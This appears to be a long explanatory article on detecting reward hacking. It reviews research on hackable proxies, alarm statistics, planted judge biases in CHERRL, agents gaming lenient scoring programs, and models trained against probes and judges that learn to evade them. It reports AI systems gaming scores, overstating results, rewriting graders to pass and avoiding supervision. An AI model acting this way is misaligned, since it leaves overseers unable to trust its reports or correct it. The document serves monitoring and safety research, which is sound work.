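In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

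That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the two-room proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both. The second policy scores better on the proxy but is worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

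Nearly every practical score is therefore hackable, so knowing that a score is hackable doesn't help a detector determine whether a system has gamed it. A score counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, even if training never takes that step or the step does little damage. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is conservative. They also show that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards. A company choosing among three fixed versions of its assistant could therefore have an unhackable score, but it would need to know how the three rank in true quality to confirm this. Retraining would also add versions that the company hadn't ranked.

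*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues, that compares the system with a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition suits a company that can use last month's assistant as the reference. But if an assistant's true quality rises by 10 points and then falls by 5 because of gaming, the assistant still beats the reference, so a detector built on this definition would miss the loss.

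### Finding the point where quality turns down

Optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. They trained agents on a proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure and plotted the true reward at each level. Optimisation pressure is a number from 0 to 1 for how hard the training pushes toward the proxy's maximum.

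The simplest of the five measures is the normalised drop height, which is how far true reward falls from its peak to the end of the curve. True reward is scaled from 0, the worst achievable, to 1, the best. If it climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2. (The printed formula subtracts in the other order and gives −0.2, although the text counts drops as values above zero.) Three other measures compare the areas, correlations or slopes on either side of the peak. The fifth also needs the results of an agent trained on the true reward. All five measures correlate strongly with one another.

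Computing any of them requires knowing the true reward throughout training. A company has only audits, and noisy audits exaggerate the drop. Suppose it runs ten weekly audits, each with a standard error of 3 points, while quality stays flat. The highest of the ten will exceed the true value by about 4.6 points on average by chance, so the company will typically see a drop from the peak that isn't real.

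The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the simulated experiments. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so this figure can't be applied to commercial scores, but their explanation is more general. Each policy corresponds to a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is wider.

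Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop training:

stop when (gain in proxy) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

Here θ is an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. If θ is 30°, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its steepest rate. If θ is 10°, training continues until the proxy rises at about 17% of that rate. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, and in most of the runs it stopped, the true reward would never have dropped. A slowing score is therefore a reason to check quality before training further, but weak evidence that quality is falling.

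The rule replaces the true-reward curve with a single number, θ, which developers still have to estimate. If θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from how developers built the proxy or from expert judgement of true quality, which again requires independent checking.

### A score that rises while quality falls

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that propose updates to themselves, with an automated gate that accepts or rejects each one. In Proposition 2, the gate scores a program by how many of 2k tasks it solves within a time limit. It accepts an update exactly when this bounded score rises, so it makes no mistakes by its own standard. The true score is the number of tasks the program eventually solves.

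The starting program solves all 2k tasks, each just after the time limit, so its bounded score is 0. Every update makes one slow task fast and gives up on another. After i updates, the program solves i tasks at once, fails i tasks and solves the remaining 2k − 2i too late to count. Its bounded score is i, and its true score is i + (2k − 2i) = 2k − i. After k accepted updates, the bounded score has climbed from 0 to k, but the true score has dropped from 2k to k. With six tasks, k is 3:

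| Accepted updates | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

By the end, the bounded score is exactly right. A detector triggered only when the score exceeds an independent check would never fire, because the two converge as quality halves. It would have to compare whether each is rising or falling. A support score has the same weakness if it is finalized when the chat ends. An assistant that used to open slow but successful refund claims could then raise its score by settling some requests immediately and dropping others.

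The decline doesn't involve an adversary, and the programs don't need to know anything about the gate. Moser and colleagues constructed the sequence by hand, so the proposition shows that a correct gate does not protect against this kind of decline, but not that training often produces it. They recommend occasionally re-evaluating with a longer time limit, which would make the lost tasks visible. It is an open question how fast quality could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

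They also prove that no automated gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if it must work for all programs, with no limit on how long they run. A program can contain a copy of the gate, run it on itself, and then give the wrong answer if the gate approves it and the right answer if the gate rejects it, so either decision is a mistake. Adding randomness doesn't help, and keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write but not impossible. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person. It also doesn't rule out gates that are usually right about the programs they meet in practice, so the practical concern is their error rates.

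### Combining several checks

One way to reduce errors is to use several checks at once. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models a personal AI agent that reports its own successes and earns a bonus for each. The review has K channels, and channel k catches a false claim with probability s_k. A false claim pays only if every channel misses it. If the channels err independently, their miss probabilities multiply, which gives the bound

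gaming rate ≤ (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K)

Suppose the support company checks claims of "resolved" by looking for repeat contacts, asking an AI judge and surveying customers, and these checks catch 60%, 50% and 40% of false claims respectively. If the checks miss claims independently of each other, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of false claims get past all three, compared with 40% for the best check alone.

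The 12% applies to all the claims the agent makes, including those the review catches. Su defines the gaming rate as the false share of claimed successes, and in the model the review corrects the claims it catches. The false share of the accepted claims can be higher. If 800 of 1,000 claims are false, 96 of them pass the review along with the 200 true ones, so 32% of the accepted claims are false. The bound therefore holds for accepted claims only if the agent doesn't make too many false claims.

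Shared errors make combining channels less effective. Suppose 20% of false claims are polite evasions that all three channels miss, and the channels err independently on the rest. For their overall catch rates to stay at 60%, 50% and 40%, they must miss 25%, 37.5% and 50% of the other false claims. All three then miss 20% + 80% × 4.7%, or about 24% of the total, twice what the formula gives. Testing each channel separately would not reveal this. Adding more channels with the same blind spot could not bring the figure below 20%, and if the weaker channels caught only claims that the best one also caught, the combined miss rate would be 40%, the same as for the best channel alone. AI judges that run on the same model may well have such blind spots, since the paired agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study usually failed together when they shared a model.

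Training can make the problem worse, because false claims that get past all three channels earn reward and become more common. If every false claim were of this kind, the channels would catch none. Su treats the catch rates as fixed and leaves agents that adapt to the channels to future work, so the bound describes a new review better than one that a system has trained against for months.

### When training favours avoiding interventions

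Whether a system learns to avoid interventions depends partly on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses agents whose chosen action may not be the one that takes effect, for example because a supervisor overrides it. It distinguishes two forms of avoidance: an agent can steer toward situations with less oversight, or it can change its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the override.

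Suppose a support assistant can send a chat to a supervised or an unsupervised queue. In the supervised queue, its preferred reply would earn 10 points, but nine times out of ten the supervisor replaces it with one worth 2, so the average score is 2.8. In the unsupervised queue, it earns 6.

A method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward will choose the unsupervised queue, because 6 is more than 2.8. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep what scores well, work this way. They give the agent an incentive to avoid oversight in both of the ways Langlois and Everitt describe.

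Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action, behaves differently. It estimates the value of an action as

immediate reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

where γ discounts later rewards. The formula takes for granted that the agent's best action will go through. It therefore credits the supervised queue with 10 points and chooses it, however often the supervisor steps in. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the same as if nobody ever modified the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to avoid the supervisor.

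A related method, Sarsa, replaces "the best action" with the next action under the current policy. If the update uses the action the agent chose, the agent ignores interventions in the long run. A small change in implementation, using the action that took effect instead, leads the agent to learn the true value of 2.8 and gives it a reason to avoid supervision. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because an agent that can't tell its actions are being modified won't learn to avoid damaging itself.

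These results apply to interventions that change an action without adding a penalty. If the score deducts 50 points for an escalation, the deduction is part of the reward, and even Q-learning will learn to avoid situations that lead to escalation. The support company's score creates an incentive to escalate less, whatever the training method. If the score had no such deduction and the training method ignored overrides, a falling intervention rate would be somewhat better evidence of real improvement.

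### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000 score rises, of which 50 come from gaming. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 gamed rises and 95 of the 950 genuine ones. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are correct.

The alarms are still useful for deciding where to look. By auditing 135 rises instead of 1,000, the company finds 40 of the 50 gamed ones. Of the 865 it doesn't audit, 10 (about 1.2%) are gamed. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.2%. The company could also run a second detector with the same error rates on the 135 flagged rises. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 32 gamed rises and about 10 honest ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining alarms would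 be right. However, the company would then miss 18 gamed rises instead of 10.

A detector that runs every week also needs a rule for how long to wait before raising an alarm. A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of problems above an allowance and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A lower threshold catches gaming sooner but causes more false alarms.

Suppose the weekly audit result normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, gaming raises the average by 1, and the allowance is 0.5. If the weekly results are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives these averages:

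| Alarm threshold | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |

Each step up in the threshold adds about two weeks of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. If an assistant abandons 110 customers a week, each two-week delay means 220 more abandoned customers, so a threshold of 5 may be less attractive than it first looks for a company with one assistant. A company that monitors 100 assistants would see a false alarm about every nine weeks even at a threshold of 5, and more than once a fortnight at 3.

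Subtle gaming takes much longer to detect. If it raises the average by only 0.5, the same as the allowance, a chart with a threshold of 4 needs about 27 weeks instead of 8. A smaller rise may go undetected for years. The chart also can't detect gaming that was already under way when the company set its baseline. If the company runs the chart on the score or the intervention rate instead of on audit results, it will flag real improvements as readily as gaming.

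### Interventions and harm in a simulated market

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates a market in which the true outcome is known. Eighty firms learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit, copy profitable competitors, and face a regulator who sees their conduct only through a noisy signal. One version of the market has fixed, machine-readable rules. Another adds randomised audits and an outcome guardrail, which triggers a review when a delayed and imperfect measure of consumer harm is high. The expected number of audits is the same in both versions.

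With the anti-gaming measures, harm fell from 0.202 to 0.177 on the model's scale, while the rate of intervention triggers rose from 0.041 to 0.098. The rise came from the new guardrail, which triggered at a rate of 0.092, while detections at the legal threshold fell slightly, from 0.041 to 0.037. A monitor that treated more interventions as a sign of worse conduct would have reported worse conduct when harm had fallen. Its baseline would also have been useless, because the regulator had added a new kind of intervention.

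The opposite pattern appears when machine-readable rules replace vague fixed ones. Triggers fell from 0.046 to 0.041, but violations rose from 0.223 to 0.271 and harm from 0.175 to 0.202. The ratio of triggers to violations, a rough equivalent of the response share, fell from 21% to 15%. It was 46% under the anti-gaming design, although some of those triggers may have affected firms that were obeying the law. The ratio is more informative than the intervention rate in these three versions of the market, but a real regulator would not know the number of violations.

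The simulation also shows that better measurement can make gaming appear to spread faster than it does. Machine-readable rules raised the share of firms that were actually just inside the limit from 0.367 to 0.411. In the regulator's signal, that share rose from 0.281 to 0.403, nearly three times as much, partly because the signal had become more precise.

A simulation can disprove a general rule with a single counterexample, and this one shows that the intervention rate can rise while harm falls. Simulations can also show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a pattern. But He chose the costs, harms and penalties instead of estimating them from an industry, so the model can't be used to estimate how often real firms, or real AI systems, behave this way.

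## Training experiments in which the gaming is known

A simulated market can show that an intervention rate sometimes misleads, but it can't show what a language model does when it trains on a flawed score. Researchers therefore train real models on scores with known flaws, usually ones they introduced themselves. In an ordinary training run, nobody measures true quality at every step, and the model may exploit several weaknesses of an AI judge at once. Researchers then can't tell when the gaming began, so they can't judge whether an alarm was early, late or false.

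In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran an experiment whose design later ones followed. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy models to imitate it and optimised a language model against the proxies. With enough optimisation, the gold reward began to fall while the proxy's score kept rising. They could see this because they had the gold reward at every step.

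### A judge with a planted weakness

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe CHERRL, a training environment in which two AI judges read every answer. A clean judge grades the answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A biased judge looks only for one irrelevant habit, such as praising itself, and returns 1 if it finds the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on the combination:

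reward = clean score + α × bonus

In the main experiments α is 0.5, so a mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the habit, as much as a very good answer without it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, on two tasks: following written instructions and answering health questions. In separate runs on each task, they gave a bonus for one of four habits: favoured words, warm closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and habit. It never took up warm closings on the instruction task or the fixed layout on health questions. The researchers suspect that it gave such answers too rarely on those tasks to discover the bonus without much longer training.

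The clean score only approximates true quality. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their grades differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is close enough to follow a trend, but the clean judge may still be biased.

On separate tests, the three gamed models did worse than a model trained without the bonus. On an instruction-following test, they scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. On the health test, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without the bonus 47.4. The model that had learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but the ones that had learned favoured words and warm closings reached 44.4 and 43.2. Because those two scored slightly higher than the untrained model, comparing them only with an earlier version would miss the harm done by the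 gaming.

### Dating the onset

CHERRL dates the onset from two measurements. The reward gap is

G(t) = average of (reward − clean score) over the answers at training step t

The two scores differ only by the bonus, so any errors the clean judge makes cancel out. With α at 0.5, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five earns it.

The other measurement, M(t), is the share of high-scoring answers that show the habit, which the software detects with fixed text patterns. An answer counts as high-scoring if its reward is at least 0.99. That takes a score of only 0.49 from the clean judge with the bonus, but 0.99 without it, so M(t) will usually exceed the share of all answers that show the habit.

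The software smooths both measurements over five steps and looks for the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. It repeats this for twelve pairs of thresholds, each combining a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The most common result becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results give a range.

| Task | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
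|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Health | Warm closings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |

The rule dates the point at which the model starts collecting the bonus in earnest. That point is vague when the habit develops slowly, and the range for the fixed layout is 142 steps wide. The rule does not check whether the clean score has stopped rising, although the researchers' formal definition of reward hacking requires true quality to be flat or falling.

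The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer contains the habit divided by the odds that a bad answer does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any gaming. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is about 0.54. A ratio above 1 means the habit is more common in good answers. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the earlier gaming began. The researchers' explanation is that training reinforces whatever appears in good answers, including habits that happen to accompany them.

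The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs. Wang and colleagues say that the pattern survives changes in the size of the bonus, but their figures are less clear. With α at 0.3, the favoured-words run on health questions has a lower ratio than the layout run on instructions (0.79 against 0.88), yet its gaming starts earlier (step 133 against 316). The order is also wrong with α at 1.0. The two runs come from different tasks, so the ratio may only be useful for comparing habits within one task. If the pattern does hold, it would make monitoring harder, because the earliest gaming would start while the model is also getting better at the task.

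Once it had started, gaming spread at very different speeds. On health questions, the favoured words went from 20% of answers to 60% in 18 steps, while the fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each habit, Qwen3-4B managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, so the layout probably spread slowly because the model had trouble producing it. A chart that compares one period with the next should easily catch a rise as fast as that of the favoured words, but could well miss one as slow as the layout's.

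### A detector that reads the training log

Once they had reference onsets, the researchers tested detectors on the six gamed runs. Their own detector is an AI agent that reads a copy of the training log with the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but without the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which habit has spread, counts how often that habit occurs at various steps, and narrows down when it began to increase sharply.

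They compared it with two simpler reasoning monitors, which check 16 evenly spaced steps and read three examples at each, including the model's written reasoning. One also receives the reward. Neither can choose where to look next or keep notes from one step to the next.

| Run | Reference onset | Agent | Reasoning monitor | Same, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 169 | 190 |
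| Instructions, fixed layout | 301 | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 | 290 |
| Health, warm closings | 68 | 75 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Health, favoured words | 91 | 86 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | no alarm | no alarm |

The agent missed none of the runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the layout run, where the agent's date still fell inside the range. Both monitors missed all three health runs. On the three instruction runs, they were off by an average of 72 steps without the reward and 100 with it, compared with 34 for the agent. Seeing the reward didn't help, which fits the argument that a score's errors can't be detected from the score itself.

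The monitors were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the tests on four of the runs, the agent's dates had a variance of 62, or a typical spread of about 8 steps. The monitors' dates had a variance of 26,962 without the reward and 14,069 with it, or spreads of about 164 and 119 steps. A company that ran such a monitor twice on the same log could get two quite different dates.

The agent did better than the monitors partly because it read more, about 1.7 million tokens (word fragments) per run compared with their 100,000. The monitors also made only 16 evenly spaced checks in a run of some 630 steps, or one about every 40 steps, so they could hardly have been precise about when the gaming began. Even with the extra reading, the agent cost only about five cents a run. When the researchers cut its budget, it often still noticed the gaming but placed the onset near the end of the run,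 where the gaming was obvious.

These results apply to dating gaming after the fact. The agent had the complete log, including the late steps in which the habit had taken over, whereas a live monitor at step 100 can't compare it with step 600. The results don't include a false alarm rate, because the researchers tested the detectors only on gamed runs. It would have been useful to test the agent on the two ungamed runs with a planted bonus and on the honest training runs, which the researchers also had.

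Some false alarms are likely. The researchers also tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, with several underlying models. One version dated the gaming to step 158 because answers were getting longer, but the gaming in that run began at step 460. Another cited formatting and chose step 121 in a run where gaming began at step 301. Training without gaming can also make answers longer and change their formatting. Even the specialised agent sometimes got the date nearly right but the cause wrong. When the score favoured certain words on health questions, the agent attributed the gaming to growing length, although the evidence it cited included the rewarded phrase.

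### When the check resembles the score

CHERRL also shows that an independent check can rate a gamed model above an honestly trained one. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model picks the better answer, the instruction model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 and the honestly trained one 8.5. The researchers suspect that the test's judge also favors the behavior the model had learned.

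In machine translation, a version of this problem is called metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The study covers two common cases, in which a metric is used either to select training data or to choose which of a system's 20 candidate translations to deliver.

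When metrics were used to pick the training data, each metric favoured the system it had helped to build, but most metrics still rated the filtered data above a random sample. The metrics disagreed more when one of them was used to pick the delivered translation. For English to Chinese, picking with a neural metric called COMET raised the system's COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered its score on chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference translation, from 43.2 to 39.8. COMET is usually more accurate than chrF, so this disagreement alone doesn't show that the translations got worse.

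Pombal and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of improvement, sentence by sentence. When they replaced a small model with a much larger one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to pick the translations, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose but chrF did not. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Without interference, a gap of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

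People saw less improvement than the scores indicated. The researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. In a 2024 translation contest, a system that used COMET to pick its output came first on automatic metrics in all eleven language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in every pair. COMET's scores matched human judgement less closely for the system that had used it.

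The usual remedy is to switch to another metric, but this works only if the two metrics have different errors. BLEURT, another neural metric, has sentence scores that correlate with COMET's at 0.75. When BLEURT was used to select translations, COMET's scores were also distorted, though less. Most neural metrics have similar designs and are trained on similar data. A support company that trains its assistant on one AI judge and checks it with another may have the same problem.

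The researchers propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It fits a statistical model, on translations that were not selected by any metric, to predict the COMET score from the scores of several other metrics. The model then predicts the COMET score that the suspect system should have received, and this prediction replaces the inflated score.

The correction improved agreement with human rankings only slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the corrected score reached 0.8278 over all system pairs, compared with 0.8277 for plain COMET. The difference was larger among high-quality systems, at 0.6846 against 0.6775. Versions with other components did better, up to 0.8656, but the researchers compared them on the same contest data, so some of that advantage may be luck. The other metrics also share some of the distortion, which limits how much any combination of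 them can correct.

The support company could also use the same calculation to flag possible gaming. It could learn from last year's chats how its score relates to repeat contacts, ratings and handling time, then look for weeks in which the score is higher than those measures would predict. A change in incoming cases could produce the same excess, so the company would still have to read some chats.

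### Flaws that nobody planted

In the work so far, researchers either planted the flaw or chose the metric that caused it. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports flaws that he left in by accident. His system assigns AI agents research problems whose answers a program can check. Each agent gets up to an hour to improve on an earlier solution. A scoring program then grades the result, and later agents build on the best attempts.

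Agents gamed a lenient scoring program four times, usually within a single iteration. In one problem, agents had to build the smallest possible network that adds ten-digit numbers. After the score had stopped rewarding networks below six parameters, one agent took two and a half minutes to produce a network that it claimed needed only one. A stricter count put the true number at five. In another problem, agents searched telescope data for passing planets and filled their lists with easy events, for which the scoring program gave uncapped credit.

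Ganesan classified all 104 agent runs across fourteen problems. In 39 runs, the score rose above that of the agent's starting solution. In eight of those 39, about one in five, the rise came wholly or partly from flaws in a scoring program that he later fixed. If one in five score rises came from gaming, the detector from the earlier example would be right in about two-thirds of its alarms instead of 30%. But these figures come from one author's preprint, with one operator and no repeated runs, and he picked problems that looked suited to search. He also didn't check the agents' logs systematically for misconduct, so there may have been more cases.

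The speed of the gaming is the main difficulty for a detector that waits for a trend. The module in Qualixar OS needs at least 50 evaluations before two of its four measures are reliable, and a problem in Ganesan's system gets at most about fifteen attempts. By the time a control chart had a baseline, other agents would already be building on the gamed solution. Treating every sudden jump as suspicious wouldn't work either, because the genuine improvements also came in rare, large steps, mostly in the first or second iteration of a session.

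The safeguards that worked were tests of the scoring program on known good and bad solutions, an independent reviewer, and hidden test data. Hidden data was less useful for problems with an exact checker, because the hidden score came from rerunning the same program and had the same flaws. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes before Ganesan spotted it in the scores, so reading the notes was an easy way to detect gaming. This works only if agents keep writing such things down. In a later run without human involvement, an agent wrote a scoring program that ranked solutions in reverse order, and none of the automated checks detected the error.

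### Training against a monitor

An obvious response to gaming is to have a monitor look for it and deduct points when it finds some. The monitor's alarms then become part of the reward, so the model can raise its score either by gaming less or by avoiding detection. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda tested how often each happens. Their study is about how to design monitors for training rather than for deployed systems.

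They built three environments, again with Qwen3-4B, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, a loophole lets a program count as correct without passing the real tests. In the medical environment, the model earns half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, the model writes short biographies under a score that gives double weight to detail, and it learns to invent facts. Without a monitor, the biographies' detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while their correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Even with equal weights, the sum of the components rose from 0.96 to 1.46, so a company that watched only the total would have seen an improvement.

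The monitors were either probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, or judges, which are larger language models that read the answer. Before training, the standard judge classified 86% of coding answers correctly and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the honest ones. The probe classified 76% correctly. In most runs, the model still gamed the score, whichever monitor deducted points.

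Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors by adding random errors to the correct verdicts. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real monitors at both limiting gaming and preserving the model's skill. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of answer repeatedly, and training favours those kinds. Su's bound doesn't account for this because it assumes fixed catch rates.

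A coding answer gets 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if the monitor raises an alarm. With a 90% accurate monitor, gaming therefore scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and sets off a false alarm 10% of the time, so it scores 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, more than gaming does. With a 70% accurate monitor, gaming scores 1.4 and honesty 0.65, so such a monitor shouldn't be enough by itself to discourage gaming. It still kept up with the real monitors, which is a sign of how badly they held up.

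A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how reliable it would remain during training. GLM 5.1 is a more capable model than the standard judge, Qwen3 235B, but was slightly less accurate on coding answers before training (85.2% against 85.7%). Models trained under GLM 5.1 still solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under the standard judge. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, but the researchers tried only four judges, and letting a judge reason before answering helped one and hurt another.

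Keeping a second judge out of training gave only limited protection. In three runs, the standard judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, while that of three other judges not used in those runs dropped by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same answers. The margins of error are wide with so few runs, but the model had apparently found weaknesses that the judges shared. Picking translations with BLEURT distorts COMET scores in a similar way.

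The researchers also compared penalties with screening, in which the software drops flagged answers from the training batch so that they earn neither reward nor punishment. Penalties had encouraged the model to shift its internal activity away from what the probe detects, and screening with a probe prevented this. The model could still game in ways the probe had missed from the start, and screening with judges brought no benefit. Stronger penalties suppressed more gaming, but when the deduction grew with how strongly the monitor suspected gaming and carried double weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

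Better designs reduced gaming in other environments. In the medical environment, combining a lower alarm threshold and easier problems with either a stronger judge or screening brought gaming down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, a stronger judge with a lower threshold stopped gaming almost entirely, while the best probe barely reduced it. No method eliminated gaming in every environment without some loss of skill.

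### How much a quiet monitor tells

The value of silence depends on both error rates. If a monitor raises no alarm about an answer, then

odds of gaming after silence = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In tests before training, the biography probe caught 68% of gamed biographies and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. The absence of a flag therefore cut the odds of gaming roughly in half (0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47). The probe caught only about 30% of the gamed biographies that emerged during training. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, the absence of a flag then multiplied the odds by 0.70 / 0.68, or about 1, so it carried almost no information.

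The number of alarms can mislead just as the intervention rate can. Suppose the number of abandoned customers grows from 44 to 100 a week, while the share that the support company's monitor catches falls from 68% to 30%. The monitor still raises about 30 correct warnings a week.

A monitor's readings can also fall when there is no gaming to detect. In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three gamed runs and used it as a penalty in seven new ones. The penalty suppressed gaming, but the model's internal activity still moved away from what the probe could detect. The probe's readings fell about as much as those of a weaker probe that had failed to stop gaming, so a supervisor couldn't have distinguished the two cases from the readings alone.

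If engineers train the support assistant on the company's quality score, the score's ten warnings become penalties, so the fact that seven no longer fire is weak evidence that service has improved. The company would learn more from a warning that never affects the score, as long as nobody later rewards the assistant for not triggering it. A random audit by people or a count of customers who come back is a safer basis for that warning than another AI judge, because AI judges share weaknesses.

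### What small models and planted flaws leave open

The two studies that track gaming step by step both use a model with four billion parameters. Such a model may miss loopholes that a larger one would find, and its trouble with the fixed layout suggests that skill limits how fast it exploits those it finds. Ganesan's agents ran on a far stronger model and often needed only one attempt. The onsets between steps 68 and 478 are therefore a poor guide to how much warning a company would get.

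Planted flaws are also easier to see than natural ones. In CHERRL, each run has a single weakness worth half of the clean judge's scale, and the resulting habits are plain in the text. A real judge might give slightly too much credit for confidence, length and politeness at once. The researchers left combined weaknesses for later work, so nobody knows whether their agent could tell them apart.

These experiments also cannot show how common gaming is, because researchers choose environments that models game. On Wong and colleagues' hard coding problems, every unmonitored run gamed the environment. On an easier set 60% did, about 70 steps later on average. Both figures depend on a loophole that the researchers added.

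The models in CHERRL and in Wong and colleagues' environments also couldn't escalate a case to anyone, so neither study measures an intervention rate or shows a model learning to avoid interventions.

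## Tests on labelled transcripts and planted faults

The detector tests in CHERRL did not provide a false alarm rate. Researchers can measure the rates of both false alarms and missed gaming with a set of cases known to be gamed or honest. They build such sets by labelling transcripts, or by introducing faults on purpose and checking which monitors raise an alarm.

### Reading finished transcripts

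*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) pools 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets of AI answers and agent transcripts. Some entries are clean. The others range from answers padded with words that the score counts to transcripts of agents rewriting the grading program so it always returns a pass. The pool keeps each dataset's own labels, which came from human reviewers, language models or fixed rules. If a gamed answer had no clean counterpart, the researchers added one from the same task or dataset where they could.

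They then tested six commercial models, mostly small and cheap ones, on 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. Without special training, each model read a task and a response and estimated the probability of gaming. The main measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random gamed case gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the researchers finished.

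| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
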